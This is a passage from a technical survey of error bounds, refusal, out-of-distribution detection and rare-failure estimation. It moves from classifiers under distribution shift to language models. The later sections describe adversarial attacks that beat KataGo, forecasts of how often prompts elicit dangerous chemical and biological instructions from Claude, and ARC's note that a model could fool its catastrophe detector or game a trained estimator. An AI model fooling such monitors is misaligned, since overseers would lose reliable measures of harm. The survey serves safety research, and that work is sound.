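In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that limits both. It receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled deployment inputs. The deployment inputs can come from any distribution, or from an attacker who knows the trained classifier and the algorithm. The algorithm refuses individual inputs, unlike the testable learners described earlier, which reject a whole deployment sample.

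A one-dimensional case shows why the unlabelled inputs are necessary. Suppose a sensor fails only within one unknown range of temperatures, and it worked at every temperature in the training data. The bad range could lie in any gap between neighbouring training temperatures. A learner that refused in every gap would refuse nearly all future readings. But a learner that has the deployment temperatures needs to refuse only in gaps that contain more than, say, 20 of them, and can answer "working" everywhere else. The bad range fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors.

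The general algorithm, Rejectron, works with any class of two-way classifiers:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes as few training errors as possible.
2. Among classifiers in the same class that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most deployment inputs not yet refused.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon$ of all the deployment inputs, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
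4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to answer whatever remains.

Rejectron uses its second classifier like the critic in the disagreement bound, but it rejects the inputs on which the classifiers disagree instead of only measuring the disagreement. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

The limit on errors assumes that the true labelling belongs to the class. The true labelling then agrees with $h$ on all the training examples. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment inputs, the true labelling would itself qualify in step 3 and the algorithm could not have stopped. The limit on refusals comes from the fact that the algorithm never refuses a training example. A rule of limited complexity that refuses none of $n$ ordinary inputs will probably refuse few new ones. With probability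 at least $1-\delta$, the share of ordinary inputs refused is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2(2n) + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. For straight lines on a chart ($d=3$), with 10,000 inputs from each source and $\delta=0.05$, the two limits trade off as follows:

| Limit on errors, $\epsilon$ | Limit on refusals of ordinary inputs |
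|---|---|
| 2% | 43% |
| 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 4.3% |

With a million inputs from each source, both limits could be 1.1%. When the two are balanced, they shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, an ordinary learner's error shrinks much faster, like $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with a shift, no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ in general. These limits apply to the deployment inputs the algorithm received. A similar guarantee, with larger constants, holds for future inputs from the same $Q$.

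The error limit is a share of all deployment inputs, including those the system refuses. If it refuses 90% of inputs, a 2% limit allows a fifth of its answers to be wrong. The refusal rate in deployment can exceed the rate on ordinary inputs by up to the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If a fifth of the pictures come from night flights and the rest are ordinary, the system might refuse that fifth and a few of the others.

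The assumptions are strong. The right answer for each input must stay the same, which rules out the remounted camera. The algorithm also needs a procedure that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, and neural network training is not guaranteed to do so. Large networks have such a high VC dimension that the refusal limit is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. Label noise also limits what can be guaranteed. If the best classifier in the class may be wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% for $\eta = 1\%$.

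Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and a second model to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, then refused any input the second model confidently identified as coming from deployment. In one test, half of the deployment inputs were upper-case letters. In another, an attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to one pixel. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the inputs it answered in both tests and refused few ordinary lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of just 0.81% on the upper-case letters. But it refused only 24% of the inputs in the second test, although half of them were copies of known mistakes. Any method that settles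 which inputs to refuse before the attack has this weakness, because an attacker who finds one input it answers wrongly can submit that input indefinitely.

### Confidence far from the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors score each input as it arrives and refuse those that seem too unfamiliar. This suits a taxiing aircraft, which can't wait for 10,000 pictures before deciding which ones to refuse. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which for a classifier is the largest probability it assigns to any class. A classifier usually computes these probabilities from its class scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$.

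Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this score can fail badly. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and each class score is a linear function within each region.
2. Beyond some value of $\alpha$, the input $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good.
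3. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear part, the gap between the top score and the next keeps growing.
4. Softmax depends exponentially on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 100%.

For example, if there are two classes and the gap is $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=2$, 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$. A common adjustment divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, but if the constant is 10, an input ten times farther out gets the same confidence as before. Refusing low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because inputs far from the training data get high confidence.

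The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and a range check would catch inputs that are too large. It doesn't apply directly to images, because their brightness values stay between 0 and 1. However, Hein and colleagues point out that networks also give confident answers to images unrelated to their training data.

Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. Each class score in such a network is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to happen, but they had no comparable result for ordinary neural networks. For those, they propose training the network to have low confidence on random noise and on the images near that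 noise that it classifies most confidently. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

### Certified detectors

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, do prove a limit, using the interval arithmetic from network verification. They let every pixel of an unfamiliar image change by up to a fixed amount and calculate an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far the score of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The confidence anywhere in that neighbourhood is then at most

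$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23%. Under complete uncertainty, it would be 10%.

During training, they penalise high limits on images from a collection of 50 million unrelated photographs. They then test the detector on other datasets using the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. The table compares their method with Outlier Exposure, which trains for low confidence on the same photographs but not on their neighbourhoods. For each method, it gives the AUC on unaltered images, the AUC after an attacker has raised the confidence of the unfamiliar images, and the guaranteed AUC.

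| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Change per pixel | Outlier Exposure | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 100 / 62.5 / 0 | 99.7 / 98.4 / 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.01 | 92.4 / 11.0 / 0 | 85.6 / 48.2 / 42.3 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 92.7 / 50.9 / 0 | 99.0 / 53.8 / 3.3 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect when the two kinds of image look very different, but it ensures almost nothing for digits and letters. The true worst case lies between the last two numbers, since the attack may miss the worst change and interval arithmetic may overestimate its effect. For the second row, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the neighbourhood penalty only to the easiest 80% of the unrelated photographs. When they applied it to all the photographs, some of which show the same kinds of object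 as CIFAR-10, confidence fell on familiar images too, and the ordinary AUC dropped to 70.0%, below the 84.3% of a network without any such training.

The method lowers accuracy on familiar images only slightly. The certified CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 90.1% of them, compared with 90.7% for Outlier Exposure. However, each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one unfamiliar image, so a high guaranteed AUC on photographs of classrooms does not guarantee a high AUC on pictures of fog.

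### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether any detector could handle every kind of unfamiliar input. The learner has training examples only from the familiar distribution. They call detection learnable if, for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, the learner's risk approaches the best that its class of detectors can achieve as the number of examples grows. If all pairs are permitted, detection is not learnable for any class that contains more than one way of separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

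A learner trained only on familiar inputs can't always find the best rule for declining, partly because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar pictures and 60% of unfamiliar ones are blurred, and the detector correctly tells familiar from unfamiliar in all the other pictures. If 10% of deployment pictures are unfamiliar, accepting blurred pictures causes errors on 6% of all pictures, and declining them causes errors on 18%. If half are unfamiliar, accepting causes errors on 30% and declining on 10%. The familiar training pictures are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell from them which rule makes fewer errors.

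Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input belongs to both distributions. For fully connected networks, they find that it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of this work, proves the same when the AUC is the measure of success. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{308}$ possible images of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so finiteness alone is little practical help.

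*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by proving that a lack of overlap is insufficient even if the learner can use any rule and there is no limit on how many examples it takes before stopping. One sufficient condition the paper finds is that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The learner can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and refuse the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Another sufficient condition is that there is no overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes.

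The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If familiar pictures of 8 × 16 pixels could lie anywhere in the space of brightness values, covering that space would take at least $10^{57}$ balls of radius 1. Real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a shift without such a gap. The plane's shadow, for instance, changes only part of the runway picture and may leave it close to familiar ones.

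Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't bound the error rate by itself, because the system can still answer familiar inputs wrongly. Refusing every unfamiliar input also discards answers that would have been correct, such as those for pictures slightly brighter than those in the training data. Engineers also need to measure how often the system is right on the inputs the detector accepts.

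### Certified refusals after a shift

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study gates that let an answer through only if its reliability score is above a threshold. A gate is certified if a binomial test-set bound shows that its precision, the share of answers it lets through that are correct, meets a target. For a target of 90%, a true precision of 95% and a failure probability of 5%, an engineer needs 179 answered test examples for an 80% chance of certification. Certifying fifty groups of users or tasks separately takes 450 examples per group, or 13,407 per group if the true precision is only 91%.

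A higher target usually means more refusals. The next table gives the certified answer rate for four systems, each with a single gate:

| System | Success rate without refusals | Target 70% | Target 80% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools | 83% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Classification of skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
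| Recommendations | 76% | 100% | 65% | 32% |

Priye and colleagues tested what happens to such certificates after a shift, using classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant by intent. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents the assistant handles. These made up about 6% of the evaluation data and 18% of the dataset's official test set. The researchers simulated a deployment in which out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, and separately turned some of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

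| Shift | Response | Precision | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old thresholds | 0.753 | – |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with the exact shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Changed answers, 5% severity | Recalibrate with new labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Changed answers, 10% severity | Recalibrate with new labels | no certificate | 0 |

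Reweighting worked for the out-of-scope requests because only their share had changed. If they make up 6.25% of the calibration data, each one should count 4.8 times and every other request about 0.75 times. The gate met its 90% target when the weights were based on the exact shares, but it refused more than half of all requests. It answered more requests when the shares were estimated, but missed the target.

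Which of these two gates is better depends on the loss assigned to a refusal. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of $c$, the exact version has a total loss of about $0.030 + 0.545c$ and the estimated version about $0.091 + 0.313c$. The exact version is better only if $c$ is less than roughly 0.27. An operator who assigns a higher loss to refusals would prefer the estimated version, even though it misses the precision target.

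Reweighting did not help when the right answers changed but the requests did not, because every request was as likely as before and so every weight was 1. New labels restored the precision at 5% severity, but the gate then refused almost half of the requests, and at 10% severity it refused all of them. An operator also has to notice the change before collecting those labels. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that checked the true answers to 5% of requests. It detected a change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, and the gate would have kept answering at its old thresholds until the change was detected.

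## Rare failures of open-ended systems such as language models

The virtual assistant in the last experiment had a fixed list of intents, so anyone could check whether it had sorted a request correctly. A general-purpose language model can accept and produce any text. Most of the methods described so far need a limited range of inputs, an exact loss, or both.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about $10^{140}$ different prompts of 30 tokens. Measuring distances between prompts does not help much, because one extra word can reverse the right answer, as when "Which of these drugs are safe together?" becomes "Which of these drugs are not safe together?" Network verification is also impractical, because widely used language models have billions of parameters, far more than the transformers in the 2025 competition.

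"Harmful" also has no exact specification. The same explanation of how a poison works could help a doctor or a murderer. Researchers often have a second model judge the reply instead. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, after reading the code and considering whether it contains bugs, ends its response with "yes". This makes the loss exact, but it measures GPT-4's assessment of the code. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that hopes to train models against such a judge. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the judge a "catastrophe detector" and concedes that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

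### Searching for failures

If someone finds a prompt with a loss of 1, the worst-case loss is at least 1, and no later test can overturn that lower bound. A failed search gives no upper bound, because it leaves almost all prompts untested. Trying a billion prompts a second for a century would cover about $3\times10^{18}$ of the $10^{140}$ prompts. Real searches choose prompts much more efficiently, but nobody knows how many failures they miss.

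The board game Go provides a good test of how much we can learn from searching for a system's failures and finding none. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries, programs trained only to beat KataGo, that won more than 97% of games against it even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversaries lose to amateurs. They mainly exploit KataGo's tendency to misjudge certain large ring-shaped groups of stones, which even novices can learn to handle.

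*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was a change KataGo's developer had already made, adding positions with ring-shaped groups to the program's training games. The second was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against each version. In the table, search depth is the number of "visits", the steps of look-ahead that the defended program makes before each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

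| Defended program | Adversary | Search depth | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
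| The same | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. KataGo with the added positions never lost to the original adversary, and KataGo after nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A developer who tested it only against those adversaries would have thought it robust. But the separately trained adversary in the table reached its 81% win rate with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute.

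Some of the searches in the nine rounds also failed. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, which made those versions look more robust. The last adversary then beat all of those versions, even at high search depths. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

A defence can still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. When the program that had been through nine rounds searched eight times as deeply, the separately trained adversary's win rate against it fell from 81% to 4%. But the effort needed for the easiest known attack is only an upper limit on the effort an attack requires, since someone may find an easier one.

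How far these results carry over to language models is debatable. The adversaries could train against a frozen copy of KataGo indefinitely, whereas a company running a language model can watch for repeated attempts and update the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind for Go as well. In other respects, robustness should be easier to achieve in Go, because it has few legal moves and a clear loser. Tseng and colleagues expect it to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

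### Counting clean trials

Random sampling does give an upper bound, although it applies to the failure rate and not to the worst single reply. Suppose the model fails on a share $p$ of uses and a tester runs $n$ independent trials. The probability that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

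For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the binomial test-set bound when there are no errors.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures on average. To show with the same confidence that the average would be below one, the tester needs 30 million trials without a failure. Showing that 10 million uses have at least a 95% chance of producing no failures takes about 580 million.

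These numbers hold only if the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them, $n$ trials with no detected failure limit the rate of detected failures to $3/n$ and the true rate to $6/n$. The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 prompts in a hundred wordings each, and the wording hardly affects the result, they give little more information than 30 trials, and the limit is close to 10%.

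The rule no longer holds when usage shifts. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely, the subpopulation bound raises the limit from 0.1% to 1%. With a factor of 1,000, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. An attacker can cause an even larger shift.

The same bound shows why it is useful to measure failure rates far below one in a million. If the rate were one in a billion during testing, a shift that made some prompts up to a million times as likely could raise it to at most one in a thousand. But confirming a rate of one in a billion by direct testing takes 3 billion trials without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from far fewer trials.

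### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A language model usually chooses each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and harmful instructions the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that produced no failures in testing may have elicitation probabilities of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-12}$, so counting failures would not distinguish them. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for a small set of prompts and forecast its highest value in a larger set.

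Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-b},$$

where $C$ and $b$ are constants to be estimated from the data. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities to a scale on which they expect the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest values and extend it.

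In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts multiplied the exponent by 2/3, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that every further factor of ten does the same:

| One prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
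| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A model can also fail even if no single prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 people each send a prompt that has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk by combining the probabilities they measured with those they forecast.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Claude from 2024. To save computing time, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a key word in it. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for up to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 for the total risk. This table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast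 was ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity | Tail extrapolation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the errors were uneven, and 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use because it sampled whole replies and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in them. The average error for the highest probability in that test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5.

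The forecasts are estimates, not upper bounds. They were too low 34% of the time for the highest elicitation probability, whereas a 95% bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. They also depend heavily on a few measurements. If the one-in-1,000 prompt in the example had an elicitation probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt would drop from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

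Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the line may bend over that range. For example, if one user in 100,000 writes in a language that the safety training barely covered, a test of 1,000 prompts will contain no such user 99% of the time. In that case, its ten riskiest prompts won't reveal the problem.

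The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they note that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with current prompts, which would help with gradual changes in usage.

Measuring a small elicitation probability can take a huge number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number with importance sampling. It draws replies from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. If the second model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each of them is 100,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-6}$.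 A thousand samples from the second model would contain about 100 harmful replies, while the same number from the original would almost certainly contain none. As with search, the samples will probably miss any of the original model's failures that the second model almost never produces, and the estimate will then be too low.

### Estimating from the model's internals

Some failures are practically impossible to find by search, yet their probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output. But the outputs behave like random numbers, so anyone who understands the function can estimate the probability of any particular output as about $2^{-256}$. ARC hopes to estimate the failure rates of neural networks by reasoning about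 their structure in a similar way.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They chose tokens whose true probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs. For the rarest tokens, direct sampling would need about 15,000 times as many runs to expect even one example.

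Two of the methods use importance sampling, so they have to find inputs that produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, does not:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the final step.
2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the token.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations.
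4. Calculate the share of combinations that would produce the token.

If the token appears only when both parts of an input have a particular rare value, and each value occurs once in 10,000 inputs, then 65,536 inputs will include six or seven with each value but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every first part with every second part produces about 43 combinations with both values, which gives the correct estimate of $10^{-8}$ if the parts are independent. If the two rare values tend to occur together, the true probability is higher than this estimate.

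Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, followed by the decomposition, and both beat direct sampling. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, which their measure of error cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows zeros. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

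Parulekar and Liu also propose a method of their own. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots\Pr(\text{failure}\mid A_{k-1}),$$

where each event $A_i$ brings the activations closer to producing the token. Eight steps with a probability of 1/10 each give $10^{-8}$, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a probability of 1/10. At each step, the method discards the activations farthest from producing the token, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. The variations follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and some of the estimates were far too low because the fit was poor in the tails.

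The new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of the decomposition, but were more scattered. Which method is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton's measure assigns a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, and by this measure the decomposition beat the new method. When the two errors counted equally, the new method did better in the one-layer and four-layer models. For a safety limit, an estimator that tends to be too high is the better choice, although it does not guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough.

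Later work at ARC avoids sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, using statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution.

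Higher-order cumulants matter most for rare events. For example, the total output of 100 independent ReLU units that each receive a standard normal input has a mean of about 39.9 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of a total above 70 is about 1.3 in 10 million. The true probability is about 1.8 in a million, some 14 times higher, because the distribution of each unit's output is lopsided, which the third-order cumulant measures.

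Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer, where the rare event was a value above 3 in the last hidden layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require, the method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, which is a hundred times lower than one in 5,695. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about two in 100 million. They acknowledge that the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Training creates structure in the weights that the calculation doesn't take into account.

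ARC conjectures that this problem has a general solution. It expects every network to have a short explanation of its structure that lets a program estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows they are independent can estimate the probability of a catastrophe at $10^{-18}$ from about 3 million samples. If the conditions instead always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but the contest still covers only random networks.

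ARC eventually plans to train a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophes is acceptably small. Such training could lower the estimate without lowering the actual frequency, much as domain-adversarial training lowered the disagreement bound without a matching fall in errors. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when the model has been optimised against it.

### Proving limits on harm

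*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that aim for a guarantee about a system's effects in the world. Each has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The power-grid proofs already have this form, with the grid's equations as the world model, the limits on generators and lines as the specification, and the mixed-integer solver as the verifier.

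For a general assistant, the world model would have to predict what people do with its replies, and the specification would have to define harm. The most serious objection is that the world model may be wrong in just those unfamiliar situations where the guarantee matters most. The possible damage is easy to calculate. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most $\epsilon$ according to the model, then

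$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \epsilon + \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the model's predictions and what really happens. Small errors can add up over time. If the distance is at most 0.0001 at each step, it can reach 0.1 after 1,000 steps. A proof that harm has a probability of one in a million would then guarantee only that the probability is below about 10%.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition addresses part of this objection. Under it, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really occur as a precaution. A model that predicts a range of outcomes doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as the true outcome stays within the range. The definition also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, in place of a single one. The model needs only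 as much detail as the specification and the setting where the system will be used require. These measures reduce the dependence on any one model, but somebody still has to show that the range or the set is wide enough. If it is very wide, the verifier may be unable to prove anything.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives bounds for a program that assigns probabilities to many theories of the world. Each theory $i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability $P(i\mid Z)$ as data $Z$ arrive. The true theory, $i^*$, must be among them, but the program isn't told which one it is.

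1. If the data come from the true theory, the average of $1/P(i^*\mid Z)$ never rises from one observation to the next. A standard inequality then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, however long the program runs.
2. The true probability of harm from an action is therefore at most $P(i^*\mid Z)\times\Pr(\text{harm}\mid i^*)$ divided by $\delta P(i^*)$.
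3. Replacing the true theory in the numerator with whichever theory gives the largest product can only raise the result, so

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \max_i \frac{P(i\mid Z)\,\Pr(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.005. Suppose the largest product comes from a theory with a posterior of 1%, under which the action has a 2% chance of causing harm. The bound is then $0.0002/0.005 = 4\%$. If harm were certain under that theory, the bound would be 200%, which is vacuous. Another version of the bound ignores theories whose posterior is below a cut-off and takes the highest probability of harm among the rest. It holds with the same confidence if the cut-off is below $\delta P(i^*)$.

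Suppose that, in the two-worlds argument, one theory corresponds to world A and another to world B. Morning data never change their relative probabilities, because the two theories differ only on night pictures. Unless world B started with a very low prior, a program that uses the bound will remain cautious about night flights as long as it has only morning data. But if world B is the true one and is not on the list of theories, the program may become confident in A and allow the flight.

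A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but the prior probabilities must sum to 1, so they are smaller on average. With a billion equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, the denominator is $5\times10^{-11}$. To prove that the probability of harm is below 1%, the program would need every theory that predicts certain harm to have a posterior below $5\times10^{-13}$. Observations can lower posteriors this far only for theories that make different predictions about the data collected so far.

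## Limiting the damage outside the model

Engineers can also let a model be arbitrarily wrong and limit the damage its mistakes can cause. If a generator's maximum is 100 MW, a short program between the network and the generator can reduce any higher setting to 100 MW, whether the network outputs 110 MW or 110,000 MW.

Vehicles are harder because each command affects what can happen next. Let $s$ be the state of the vehicle, such as its position, heading and speed. The engineer tries to show that $s$ never enters a harmful region, whatever sequence of commands the network gives. This result avoids the two-worlds argument because it holds whether the network's commands are right or wrong. But the engineer has to know how the vehicle moves, and has to measure $s$ without relying on the network.

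### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

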